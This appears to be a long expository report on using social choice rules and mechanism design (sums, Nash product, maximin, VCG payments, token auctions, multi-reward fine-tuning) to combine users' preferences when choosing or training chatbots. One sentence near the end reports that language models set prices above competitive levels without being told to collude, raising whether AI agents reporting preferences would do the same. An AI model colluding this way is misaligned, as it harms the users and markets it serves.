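One possible unit is a small shift in probability from N to B, which every user would welcome. Ana's utility from B is 10, so we divide all her utilities by 10, and we divide Ben's by 18 and Caro's by 20. The shift then adds the same amount to everyone's utility. Adding the rescaled utilities gives one of Harsanyi's weighted sums, and a shift from N to another outcome would give different weights.

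Using a shift from N to P as the common unit leads to relative utilitarianism. P is best for everyone and N is worst, so dividing each user's utilities by their utility from P gives everyone a range from 0 to 1.

The company could also multiply the chance of every outcome except N by the same factor, e^t, and reduce the chance of N so that the chances still add up to 1. This multiplies each user's expected utility by e^t, which adds t to its logarithm. Ranking the models by the sum of these logarithms gives the same order as ranking them by the product of the utilities, called the **Nash product**.

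| Change used as the unit | Rule | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift chance from N to B | A Harsanyi weighted sum | 5.06 | 3.00 | 4.14 | A |
| Shift chance from N to P | Relative utilitarianism | 1.20 | 1.62 | 1.49 | B |
| Multiply the chances of all outcomes except N | Nash product, in logarithms | 8.29 | 8.19 | 8.70 | C |

Each unit passes the test, but each leads to a different choice of model. For a group with sufficiently varied preferences over gambles, Caradonna and Raines prove that every valid unit shifts probability, multiplies it in this way or combines the two. This partly answers Weymark's complaint that the choice of numbers is arbitrary, because most ways of stretching the users' utilities leave them without a common unit. But the result still permits both expected utilities and their logarithms, and it does not determine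 the weights.

Choosing between the units involves a value judgement. Using the shift from N to B implies that all three users gain equally from having B instead of no chatbot. Because B does little for Ana compared with A, this unit greatly increases the weight of her preference for A. Using the shift from N to P implies that everyone gains equally from the best possible outcome. With the Nash product, a given percentage gain over having no chatbot counts the same for every user. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between valid units may require further economic or ethical considerations.

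They apply the theory to a choice between two taxes on three households. Each household buys two goods, both priced at 1.

| Household | Income | Share spent on good 1 | Weight of a 1% loss in the common unit | Weight of a 1% loss in money-metric utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 20% | 1 | 1.11 |
| Second | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1.33 |
| Third | 2 | 80% | 1 | 3.33 |

One policy taxes good 1, raising its price by about 43%, and the other taxes good 2, raising its price by about 59%. To a first approximation, each raises one unit of revenue. The planner measures every household's loss in a common unit, a percentage increase in everything the household consumes. Total losses are 0.65 from the tax on good 1 and 0.88 from the tax on good 2, so the planner taxes good 1.

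**Money-metric utility** instead measures how much money a household would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. With Caradonna and Raines's reference prices of 2 for good 1 and 1 for good 2, the total loss is 1.55 from the tax on good 1 and 1.31 from the tax on good 2, so the planner taxes good 2 instead. No common change adds equally to all three households' money-metric utilities, although the amounts look comparable because they are all in money at the same prices.

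The reversal depends largely on the third household, which has twice the income of the others and spends most of it on good 1. Money-metric utility gives its percentage losses about three times the weight of the first household's, while the common unit gives them equal weight. Adding losses in dollars at current prices would produce a tie, since both taxes take one unit of money. The percentage unit has the same effect as a welfare weight with an elasticity of 1, which is why it favours the tax on good 1. Someone who thinks that losing 1% of income hurts a poor household more than a rich one would still give the poorer households extra weight.

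## Choosing a rule and checking who loses

A company still needs a rule for turning its users' preferences into one decision, whether it has put them on a common scale or decided that it can't. The best-known rules rely on different comparisons between people, and the three invented users would get different models under different rules.

### The comparisons each rule needs

In the table, uᵢ(x) is the value of model x to user i, p(x, y) is the share of users who prefer x to y, and m is the number of models.

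| Rule | How it chooses | What the company must know | Choice for the invented users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Largest Σ uᵢ(x) | Gains in a common unit | A |
| Maximin | Largest minᵢ uᵢ(x) | Who is worse off | Depends on who is worst off to begin with |
| Nash product | Largest Π (uᵢ(x) − dᵢ) | A baseline dᵢ for each user, but no common unit | C, if dᵢ is each user's worst model |
| Majority | p(x, y) > ½ for every other y | Rankings | B |
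| Borda | Largest Σ p(x, y) / (m − 1), summed over every other y | Rankings | B |
| Maximal lottery | Chances q(x) for which Σ q(x)·(p(x, y) − p(y, x)) ≥ 0, whatever y is | Rankings | B for certain |
| Random dictatorship | The favourite of a user drawn at random | Each user's favourite | A with a chance of ⅓, B with ⅔ |

The dollar values can't settle the maximin choice, which changed from C to B earlier when all of Ana's numbers rose by 10. If Ana's life is so hard that she would still be the worst off with A, then under maximin the company should choose A, even if she gained only a cent and the others lost a great deal.

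Majority voting and the Borda count often agree, as they do here, but the Borda winner can depend on which other options are on the list. Suppose three users rank the options X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to each of the others, but the Borda scores are 0.6 for X, 0.7 for Y and 0.2 for Z, so Y wins the Borda count. If the company removes Z, which every user ranks below Y, X wins under both rules.

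### The Nash product and its baseline

The baseline in the Nash product represents what each user would have if the group reached no agreement, an idea from John Nash's theory of bargaining. If the baseline is each user's worst model, A and B each leave at least one user with a gain of zero, so their products are zero. C wins with a product of 15 × 6 × 5 = 450.

The company doesn't need a common unit for this rule. Dividing all of Ana's values by three divides every product by three, so the models stay in the same order. The same change moves the largest sum from A to B. But changing the baseline can change which model has the largest product just as easily as changing the unit can change which has the largest sum.

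| Baseline | Product for A | Product for B | Product for C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each user's worst model | 0 | 0 | 450 | C |
| Ana's baseline $10 lower | 0 | 800 | 750 | B |
| Ben's and Caro's baselines $20 lower | 12,000 | 0 | 9,750 | A |
| Everyone's baseline $100 lower | 1,300,000 | 1,188,000 | 1,279,950 | A |

In the second row, Ana would be $10 worse off with no chatbot than with B, so B counts as a $10 gain for her instead of no gain, and the rule no longer protects her from it. Users who depend heavily on having a chatbot lose influence over which one they get, much as a negotiator with a poor fallback has to accept worse terms. This is a questionable way to treat dependent users, though it may be a reasonable prediction of how people would bargain.

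In the last row, the baseline is so low that the differences between models are small percentages of each user's total gain. Multiplying by small percentages has nearly the same effect as adding them, so the product ranks the models in the same order as the sum. If all three baselines fall by the same amount, A overtakes C once the drop reaches about $51.

Using each user's worst model as the baseline also makes the result depend on irrelevant options. Adding the faulty model D from the earlier example lowers Ben's baseline by $24 and Caro's by $30. The products become 21,600 for A, 0 for B and 15,750 for C, so adding a model that nobody wants changes the choice from C to A. A baseline such as having no chatbot avoids this problem, but the company then has to measure how much each user would lose without one.

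### Which rule people prefer

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's idea of a good compromise is closer to the sum or the Nash product. They asked American adults recruited online to choose between three health proposals affecting three equal-sized groups. In one scenario, one proposal saved the groups $1, $101 and $101 on a medical visit, and another saved each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

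When the two rules disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, 54% of their choices matched the Nash product and 17% matched the sum. Charts raised the share for the Nash product to between 67% and 76%. Participants also preferred the Nash product's choices to those of maximin and to those of a sum with an inequality penalty of any size.

The numbers-only result is hard to interpret because, when both rules favoured the same proposal, participants chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Some people may have picked the most equal proposal when they saw one. The scenarios also measured every benefit from zero. If all the savings in the example were $100 larger, the unequal proposal would have the larger product too, and the study doesn't show whether people would then change their choices.

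The choice of rule doesn't always affect the decision. Moore and colleagues found that the sum and the Nash product disagreed in 17% of randomly generated scenarios and 15% of cases in a dataset about everyday moral dilemmas, but in only 0.7% of cases from a large survey about trolley problems. They call these figures rough because the rate of disagreement depends heavily on how one turns each case into numbers.

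Language models' answers are poor evidence for a company choosing one rule over another. GPT-4 usually favoured the Nash product when the two rules disagreed in the simpler scenarios. But when they agreed, its choices matched the shared answer no more often than chance in three of four versions of the test. In *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) tried to find each language model's rule within the family of power means by asking it a series of questions about a disaster. When the search began at the sum, all four models they tested ended up close to it. When it began at concern for only the worst off, the models' answers tended to favour equality more. The researchers suggest that the models may have been agreeing with whatever the questions seemed to imply.

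### Using chance to share the outcome

A **maximal lottery** picks an option at random, with the chances set so that no alternative would beat the lottery in a vote on average. For the invented users, B beats both other models, so the lottery always picks B. In the earlier group, where majorities preferred A to C, C to B and B to A, each model has a one-in-three chance. Nash learning searches for a lottery of this kind.

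**Random dictatorship** lets one user, chosen at random with equal chances, decide alone. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, but the rule never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favourite. On average, it would give Ana $10, Ben $5.33 and Caro $6.67. Model C, which the rule can't select, would give them $15, $6 and $5, so Ana and Ben would both be better off with it.

Few users would accept a coin toss over which model to retire, but chatbots' answers are already partly random. If a chatbot answered one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time, people who ask many questions would get some of the answers they like, rather than having everything depend on one draw.

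### Systems that combined predicted preferences

Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind built several rules into one system in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). Participants wrote their opinions on political and moral questions, and a language model drafted statements that the group might accept. A second model predicted how much each participant would like each draft, and the system combined those predictions into a group score. Participants preferred the winning statements to the best human-written opinions. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the result.

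Google DeepMind researchers presented the Habermas Machine in *Science* in 2024. It predicted how each participant would rank draft statements, then combined the predicted rankings using a voting method based on majority comparisons. Participants criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. On average, they preferred its statements to those written by human mediators. Using rankings avoids comparing ratings between people but discards how strongly each person prefers one draft to another, though the written criticisms may have supplied some of that information.

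*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to chatbot training. It sorts people into groups with similar preferences, trains a reward model for each group, and trains the chatbot to raise the lowest average reward among the groups. The paper reports large improvements for minority groups. However, each group's reward model has an arbitrary zero, so maximin requires an assumption about where each group's zero lies.

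### The impact of a model on each user

Measuring every user's gain from a common reference point provides such a zero. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses as its reference point a model that chooses between two responses with equal probability. The paper shows how to find the best model under different rules without searching through the model's parameters.

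The central assumption is that a user's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as its detail and warmth. Let θₙ be the list of user n's weights, and α the list of differences in features between two responses. The user then gains α·θₙ from getting the first response instead of the second. The features can include squares or combinations of simpler ones, so the assumption is less restrictive than it sounds.

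Suppose a model gives the first response with probability P. Its **impact** is the list of numbers

ψ = average over all prompts of α·(P − ½),

and user n's welfare is

Uₙ = θₙ·ψ.

This is an inner product, so we multiply the impact on each feature by the user's weight for that feature and add up the results. The impact is how much of each feature the model delivers compared with a coin toss. Two models with the same impact give every user the same welfare, even if their parameters are very different.

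For example, suppose each prompt offers two responses, which differ by 2 units of detail on half of all prompts and by 2 units of warmth on the other half. A model that gives the more detailed response with probability P₁ and the warmer one with probability P₂ has an impact of (P₁ − ½, P₂ − ½). Ana gains 4 from each unit of detail and Ben loses 2, while both gain 1 from each unit of warmth.

| Rule | Chance of the detailed response | Chance of the warm response | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total |
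|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 100% | 100% | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Largest sum with nobody below zero | 75% | 100% | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Random dictatorship | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The possible impacts in this example form a square whose sides run from −½ to ½. With more features and prompts, they form a many-sided shape without dents or holes. Total welfare is a weighted sum of the impact's coordinates, so a computer can use standard methods to find the impact with the largest total. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that some model produces each impact inside the shape, and that models can come as close as we like to those on the edge. A single model can therefore reproduce the random dictatorship in the last row by giving the detailed response half the time and the warm response nearly always.

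The same theory describes standard RLHF. If the prompts in training match those in use, the fitted model has the same impact as answering each prompt by drawing a random labeller and following that person's choice. When Ana and Ben label equally often and are always consistent in their choices, RLHF produces the last row of the table, with half of the largest possible total. This equivalence assumes that the model reproduces the fitted probabilities. It no longer holds when developers push a chatbot further towards whichever response scores higher, as they often do.

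### Limits on harm

In the first row, Ben is worse off than he would be with a coin toss. A company could rule this out by choosing the impact that maximises

Σ wₙ·(θₙ·ψ), subject to θₙ·ψ ≥ bₙ for every user n,

where wₙ is the user's welfare weight and bₙ is the lowest welfare the company will accept for that user. With a floor of zero, the model has to give the detailed response less often. At 75%, Ben breaks even, and Ana loses 1 so that he can gain 0.5.

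Wojtowicz and colleagues show that every floor of this kind has the same effect as giving extra weight to the users it protects. In the example, Ben's preferences count twice as much as Ana's. His doubled loss from a unit of detail is 4, which equals Ana's gain, so the floor, rather than the weighted total welfare, determines how often the model should be detailed. The extra weight also measures how much of the original total the company gives up when it raises the floor slightly.

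The floor can take other forms. A company could let each user lose at most 5% of the most they could ever gain, or set everyone's floor at the highest level that all users can reach, which is maximin. It could also let people lose more when others gain enough. If γ measures how much users care about the public good, a loss is acceptable when

(1 − γ) × the user's loss ≤ γ × the average gain.

With the model in the first row, Ben loses 0.5 and the average gain is 1, so the loss is acceptable if γ is at least ⅓.

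Companies can set floors for groups by using the group's combined weights in place of one user's. This takes much less data than protecting each user separately, but a group can meet its floor while half its members lose as much as the other half gain.

Another advantage of a floor of zero is that the company can check it without unit comparability. Multiplying all of Ben's weights by 10 turns his −0.5 into −5, but no positive multiplier can make it a gain. A floor set as a percentage of each user's own best outcome doesn't require unit comparability either. But a floor of −0.1 for everybody requires a common unit, and so does maximin. Whichever floor it uses, the company needs a common unit to choose the model with the largest total among those that meet the floors.

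All these floors depend on the reference point. A new model might be better for Ben than a coin toss but much worse than his current one. A company replacing a model should therefore measure gains and losses relative to the current one.

### Results from four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to four sets of human choices. In the first, people decided which of two patients should get a kidney, based on features such as years spent waiting. In the second, 19 people involved with a food charity chose which of two recipients should get a donation. In the third, 2,387 annotators judged responses from language models, and in the fourth, people answered trolley problems from the Moral Machine survey.

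| Dataset | Choices per person | Choices predicted correctly | Average majority margin | Share of total welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language model responses | 57 | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 45 | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side, so 0.66 corresponds to a split of 83% to 17%. Random dictatorship lost less when people agreed more. In theory, it can lose almost everything if a few people care intensely about something that the majority mildly opposes, but none of the datasets had that structure. The paper describes the losses as limited, but 42% is a large loss for a rule whose main advantage is that it discourages false reports.

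For the language model responses, some annotators did worse under the largest-sum rule, RLHF and random dictatorship than they would have with a coin toss. Floors prevented these losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of this drop was due to a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. Dropping them from the data would let the others gain, so a company that reports only averages would have an incentive to do so.

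The individual results are less certain than the totals. The researchers estimated each person's weights from their choices with the Bradley-Terry model, so the size of the weights depends on how consistently that person chose. They also used a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, more strongly for people who made fewer choices. Someone who labelled 20 pairs may therefore count for less in the total than someone with the same tastes who labelled 200.

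The trolley results deserve particular caution. Log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions, was 1.005 for these choices, worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. The fitted weights must have greatly exaggerated how sure people were, and those weights determine how much each person counts.

The assumption that utility is a weighted sum caused fewer problems. For kidneys, adding squared features improved the predictions, but a company that ignored them would have lost only 1.1% of total welfare. For language model responses, the loss was 4%. Who affects whom was much harder to estimate. When the researchers estimated each person's effect on every other person from two random halves of the data, the two sets had a correlation of 0.90 for kidneys, 0.39 for language model responses and 0.08 for trolley problems.

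### Guarantees for separate groups

When users can receive different answers, a company can try to serve several groups well at once. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion results of Gölz and colleagues from the whole population to groups that the company names in advance.

This is difficult because groups overlap. A user may be a teacher, over 60 and new to AI, but can receive only one answer to a question. Training separately for every combination of 10 groups could require 1,024 training problems, many with hardly any data. The paper's algorithm, GLHF, instead keeps one lottery over responses for each group and draws a user's answer from a weighted mix of their groups' lotteries. When that user compares two responses, the algorithm updates each of those lotteries, so it needs only one comparison per person.

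With enough data, no fixed lottery would beat GLHF's answers by more than a small margin in an average vote within any of the groups. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with the same parameter β, each group's distortion is then at most about

(β/2) · (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1).

Nash learning guarantees the same for the population as a whole. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee lower distortion in general, because group membership may be unrelated to what people want. But if nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the limit on drift from the original model allows that response, the group's distortion approaches 1.

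The guarantee requires a lot of data. For six groups and four responses, the published formula implies that keeping the margin below 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes roughly 210,000 comparisons from the smallest group. That number rises slowly with more groups, but if the smallest group makes up 1% of users, the total sample would need to be about 21 million comparisons.

GLHF did well with far less data in an experiment that used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The researchers simulated one comparison for each person in the training sample and limited how far any method could depart from serving the four coffees equally often. They measured distortion for the worst-served of six overlapping groups, some defined by age, gender and coffee expertise.

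| Method | Coffee ratings | Simulated ratings of chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF for everyone together | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| All options equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Learning from pooled preferences made the average coffee drinker better off than serving the four coffees equally, but it made several groups worse off. A company that checked only the average would have missed those losses. Serving the options equally did much worse with the chatbot answers, partly because two of the six were factually wrong.

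The two studies provide limited evidence about real users. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, produced the chatbot ratings by imitating 16 types of people. In the coffee study, the researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at part of the data. Both studies also treat different people's ratings as comparable, and the distortion ratio depends on where the zero is on the rating scale.

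GLHF also can't help when everyone has to receive the same answer, because its improvement comes from personalisation. For the same reason, it offers no way to decide which model to retire. A group's average is weak evidence about members with unusual tastes, or about people whose needs don't match any of the groups the company named.

### An audit of the choice

A company can check how much its decision depends on the rule before it announces the result. Suppose the invented company now runs C and wants to switch to A because A has the largest dollar total. It would first recalculate every user's gain or loss in other defensible units. In the table, the weighted values use an elasticity of 1 and are in dollars to Ana.

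| Change | Unit | Ana | Ben | Caro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From C to A | Dollars | +15 | −6 | −5 | +4 |
| From C to A | Weighted by income | +15 | −48 | −25 | −58 |
| From C to A | Equal range | +0.50 | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| From C to B | Dollars | −15 | +2 | +5 | −8 |
| From C to B | Weighted by income | −15 | +16 | +25 | +26 |
| From C to B | Equal range | −0.50 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.25 |

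Next, the company should publish the distribution of gains alongside the total. With three users, it can list each one's gain or loss, but with millions it can instead report the share who lose, the median change and the average loss among the worst-affected 5%. Breaking these figures down by language, country, subscription plan and main use of the chatbot would show whether the losses fall mostly on one group.

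The company should then find out which users lose the most and why. Ben loses the most from a switch to A, whichever of the three units the company uses. If he needs the model for an urgent legal problem, the company might keep C available to him, compensate him or reconsider the switch.

In a large dataset, some of the people who seem to lose most will seem to only because of measurement error. The company can reduce this problem by using one half of each person's answers to identify the largest losers and the other half to measure their losses. If most of the losses disappear in the second half, the company shouldn't claim to know who the losers are. Given the low correlations for language model responses, this will probably happen often with individuals, though estimates for large groups should be more stable.

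Finally, the company should separate the conclusions that hold in every reasonable unit from those that depend on the choice of unit. Switching from C to A helps Ana and hurts Ben and Caro in all three units. But the switch raises the weighted total only if the elasticity of the marginal utility of money is below about 0.17, far below the range that Freeman and Groom find plausible for Britain. Within that range, B has the largest weighted total, while the Nash product is still largest for C when the baseline is each user's worst model. The company can still choose A, but it would have to say that it values a dollar to Ana nearly as much as a dollar to Ben.

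## Getting truthful reports with and without payments

A company that combines its users' preferences has to ask them what they want, and users who know how it will use their answers may get a result they prefer by lying. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism makes truthful answers each buyer's best strategy when the company can sell an upgrade to one person at a time. But the company can't sell model B to Ben alone if all three invented users have to share one model.

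### Ben's best false report

Suppose the company asks Ana, Ben and Caro for their dollar values and keeps the model with the largest sum. If everyone is honest, model A wins with $30, and Ben gets nothing from that model. If he says that B is worth $21 to him instead of $8, B's total rises to $31 and B wins. He gains $8 by lying and pays nothing. Any figure above $20 works while the others are honest, so he doesn't need to know their values exactly. Ana can exaggerate too, and then the result depends only on who names the largest number.

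A cap on the reports limits how much users can exaggerate, but it also changes the rule. If nobody may claim more than $100, and each user claims $100 for their favourite and nothing for the rest, the totals are $100 for A, $200 for B and zero for C. These totals only count first choices, although the company asked how strong each user's preferences were.

With a million users and the same cap, one person's exaggeration moves the average by at most a hundredth of a cent, so few people would bother to work out how best to lie. But exaggerating still carries no penalty, and an organised group can move the average further by exaggerating together.

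### Charging users for their effect on others

The **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism**, named after three economists, makes exaggeration expensive. The company still chooses the model x* with the largest reported sum, but user i has to pay

pᵢ = maxₓ Σ vⱼ(x) − Σ vⱼ(x*), with both sums over every user j except i.

The first term is the highest total value the other users could have had without user i, and the second is the total they get. The difference is how much they lose because user i takes part.

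Including Ana changes the company's choice from B, which is worth $18 to Ben and Caro, to A, which is worth nothing to them. She therefore pays $18 and keeps a net gain of $12. Ben and Caro don't change the choice, so they pay nothing.

The formula gives each user a price list. This is Ana's.

| Model | Worth to Ben and Caro | Price to Ana | Worth to Ana | Ana's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $18 | $30 | $12 |
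| B | $18 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| C | $11 | $7 | $15 | $8 |

The prices depend only on what Ben and Caro report, so Ana's report only determines which row she gets. Her net gain in each row is the total value to all three users minus $18. The company picks the row with the largest total, so if she reports honestly, it picks the best row for her.

On Ben's list, A is free, C costs $10 and B costs $20. If he falsely claims that B is worth $21 to him, he gets B and pays $20 for something worth $8 to him. He therefore loses $12 by telling a lie that previously gained him $8.

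The payments also work with welfare weights if the company multiplies each user's values by their weight and divides the resulting charge by the same weight. With an elasticity of 1, B wins and nobody pays. But the mechanism gives users no reason to be honest about their income. If Ana claimed to earn as little as Ben, A would win and she would pay $14.25.

### What happens to the $18

Ben and Caro get no compensation for losing B. Ana's payment goes to the company, which leaves the three users with $12 of value between them, less than any of the models would have given them for free.

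Giving the $18 to Ben and Caro would make Kaldor's hypothetical compensation real, but it can also bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose they split Ana's payment, which equals the total value they report for B. If Ben claims that B is worth $19 to him, B's total becomes $29, still less than A's. Ana's payment then rises from $18 to $29, and Ben's half rises from $9 to $14.50.

The company can refund money without giving users a reason to misreport, as long as each refund doesn't depend on the recipient's own report. For example, it could give each user a third of what it would have collected if that user had stayed out. Without Ben, Ana would have paid $10, so Ben gets $3.33. Caro gets $2.67 by the same reasoning, and Ana gets nothing. That leaves $12, which the company has to keep or give to someone outside the group.

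### When VCG payments fail

The price list subtracts each price from the most a user would pay, so it relies on quasi-linear utility. Suppose another user, like Ana, would pay at most $30 for A and $15 for C, but any payment above $10 incurs a $10 overdraft fee. Counting the fee, A is worth $40 to them and C is worth $25. At Ana's prices, C would leave them $18 better off and A only $12. If they honestly report the most they would pay, they get A, so they would do better to understate A's value.

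Users must also be able to pay. In the eviction example, if Ben reports the $20,000 he would want for giving up B, B wins and he owes the $3,000 that A is worth to Ana, but he can raise only $1,000. If he reports that $1,000 instead, A wins.

Users who work together can avoid paying. If Ben and Caro each claim that B is worth $50, B beats A by $100 to $30. If only one of them took part, B would still win by $50 to $30, so neither changes the choice and neither pays. Ben could do the same on his own with a second account. Software might also collude without anyone intending it. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, notes that language models set prices above the competitive level even when nobody told them to collude. It is unclear whether AI agents that reported preferences for their users would behave similarly.

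### An auction for each word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, propose an auction that merges several bidders' models at this step. Each bidder has a model, which gives token t the probability pᵢ(t), and makes a bid bᵢ. The main rule is a weighted average:

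q(t) = Σ bᵢ·pᵢ(t) / Σ bᵢ

Suppose an airline and a resort share an advertisement, and the next word is either "fly" or "stay". The airline's model gives "fly" an 80% chance, and the resort's model gives it 20%. If each company bids $1, the merged chance of "fly" is 50%.

The payment follows the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The auction draws a random number between 0 and 1 and prints "fly" if the number is below the merged probability. If the number is 0.4, the airline needed a bid of about 50 cents to get "fly", so it pays 50 cents. The airline pays nothing if the number is 0.1, because "fly" would have appeared without its bid, or if the number is 0.7, because "stay" appears. On average, it pays about 12 cents for this word.

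The design doesn't require a dollar value for any piece of text. It assumes only that a bidder prefers one set of probabilities to another if every token's probability is closer to the one they want and on the same side of it. A bidder who wants a 60/40 split prefers 70/30 to 80/20, but they might or might not prefer 50/50 to 80/20, because those fall on opposite sides of 60/40. Under this assumption, a higher bid never gives a bidder a worse result. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities doesn't guarantee this. With that method, a token that two bidders both want half the time can appear 56% of the time if they disagree about the other tokens.

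The weakness is that the company must already know each bidder's true model. In the theory, bidders can choose their bids strategically but can't submit a false model.

Dütting and colleagues demonstrated the merging with a custom version of Google's Bard and invented brands. As the airline's share of the bids fell, the weighted average produced an ad for the airline alone, then joint ads (at shares between 75% and 40%), and finally an ad for the resort alone. The method worked less well for two rival hotels, Gamma Hotel and Beta Resort. When their bids were nearly equal, the text mixed up their names and advertised a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel". Averaging two users' preferred answers to a medical question could go wrong in the same way, with more serious results.

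### Choosing among complete replies

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, point out that a bidder in a token auction may pay for the start of a sentence before the next word, such as "not", reverses its meaning. In their mechanism, MOSAIC, bidders score complete replies instead.

VCG payments would not work well here because they require the company to find the best possible reply, and nobody can search every possible text. If the search is inexact, honesty may no longer be the best policy. MOSAIC instead generates a limited number of candidate replies and picks one at random, giving each reply y a chance proportional to

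(π_ref(y) / π_gen(y)) · exp(Σ rᵢ(y) / τ).

Here rᵢ(y) is the reply's value to bidder i, π_ref(y) is the probability of the reply under the company's usual model, and π_gen(y) is its probability under the model that drafted the candidates. A larger τ keeps the result closer to the usual model. On average, each bidder pays

pᵢ = (i's expected value) − τ · ln Σ q₋ᵢ(y)·exp(rᵢ(y) / τ),

where q₋ᵢ(y) is the chance of reply y if bidder i reports zero for everything. Honesty is then the best policy for any set of candidates, however few there are.

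Suppose the company drafts three replies that the invented users value at the same dollar amounts as models A, B and C, its usual model is equally likely to give each one, and τ is $10. The mechanism then picks A 51% of the time, C 34% and B 15%.

| User | Expected value | Payment | Net gain | Expected value with no auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $20.32 | $6.61 | $13.71 | $15.00 |
| Ben | $3.26 | $0.55 | $2.71 | $4.67 |
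| Caro | $3.23 | $0.61 | $2.62 | $5.00 |

All three would be better off if the company gave them its usual model's replies and held no auction. The auction raises the total value of the reply by $2.14, but the company collects $7.77. Staying out doesn't help any of them, because it has the same effect as reporting a value of zero for every reply, which is never better than reporting honestly. Charging more than the auction adds in value may suit a company that sells advertising, since revenue is one of its aims, but it would be a strange way to serve users.

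MOSAIC also assumes quasi-linear utility, and bidders must be able to score every candidate, directly or through a model of their own. Soumalias and colleagues tested it on 50 queries with 25 random seeds each, using invented advertisers and Meta's Llama 2. When the drafting model had descriptions of the advertisers, 20 candidates brought results close to the researchers' estimate of the optimum, using about as much computing as five ordinary queries. Without the descriptions, extra candidates didn't make the replies more valuable to the advertisers. Software played the advertisers, so the tests don't show whether people would understand the rules well enough to be honest.

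*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps VCG payments but uses an inexact search. If the search finds a total value within ε of the best possible, an honest advertiser loses at most ε by taking part, and the platform has to add at most ε per advertiser.

### Payments for shaping a model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply VCG payments to training. Several groups share one model, and each reports a reward model and its number of members, wᵢ. The company chooses the model θ that maximises

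Σ wᵢ·vᵢ(θ) − D(θ),

where vᵢ(θ) is the average reward that a member of group i gets from the model's responses, and D(θ) is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Each group pays the amount by which its presence lowers this total for the others, with the penalty included.

Without payments, a group that prefers some responses to others but gives even its least favourite a positive reward can always gain by understating that reward. The researchers tested two simpler lies by fine-tuning Llama 2 for two simulated groups, one valuing harmlessness and the other humour. A group could claim to be larger than it was, or exaggerate its disagreement with the other group. Both lies gave the group a model it liked better, but once it had to pay, reporting truthfully gave it the best result in every case. A second test, on summaries, set faithfulness against general quality. The groups were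 reward models with made-up sizes, so the experiments illustrate the theorem but don't add evidence about people.

Sun and colleagues scale every group's rewards to the same maximum or the same total, then subtract the payment from the reward. This makes a strong interpersonal comparison, because it treats a unit of reward as worth the same amount of money to every member of every group. If one group's members would pay three times that amount for the same improvement, the group does best to claim three times its true size. The payments make honest reporting the best choice for every group only if the company uses the right exchange rate between reward and money.

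Calculating the payments also takes a lot of compute. The company has to know which model it would have trained without each group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. It could use saved versions from the main run instead, but a group's report affects those versions, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be the group's best strategy. Stopping the extra runs early keeps honesty the best strategy, but the company may then pay some groups. Measurement error matters less, because if it never changes a reward by more than ε, a group gains at most 2ε per member by lying.

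The method doesn't extend to maximin or the Nash product, because neither is a sum from which the company can subtract one group's share.

### When the bidders are ordinary users

Dütting et al. and Soumalias et al. designed their auctions for advertisers, though both say their methods could have other uses. Most newer work also focuses on advertisers. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (2025) uses VCG payments to decide which follow-up question a chatbot asks on behalf of advertisers, and *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) prices advertisements by how likely the reader is to engage with them.

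The person who reads the reply doesn't bid in these designs. In MOSAIC, the company's usual model represents the reader's interests, and τ determines how much those interests count. If readers become the bidders, the usual model has to represent something else, such as accuracy or the safety of people outside the conversation.

Advertisers can also estimate what an advertisement is worth from their sales, but users often can't judge an answer until they have read it, and a patient may never learn that a confident medical answer was wrong. An advertiser that loses an auction misses some customers, while a user who loses may get a worse answer to an urgent question. Both auctions also give more influence to whoever bids more, which would bring back the advantage Ana gets from her income.

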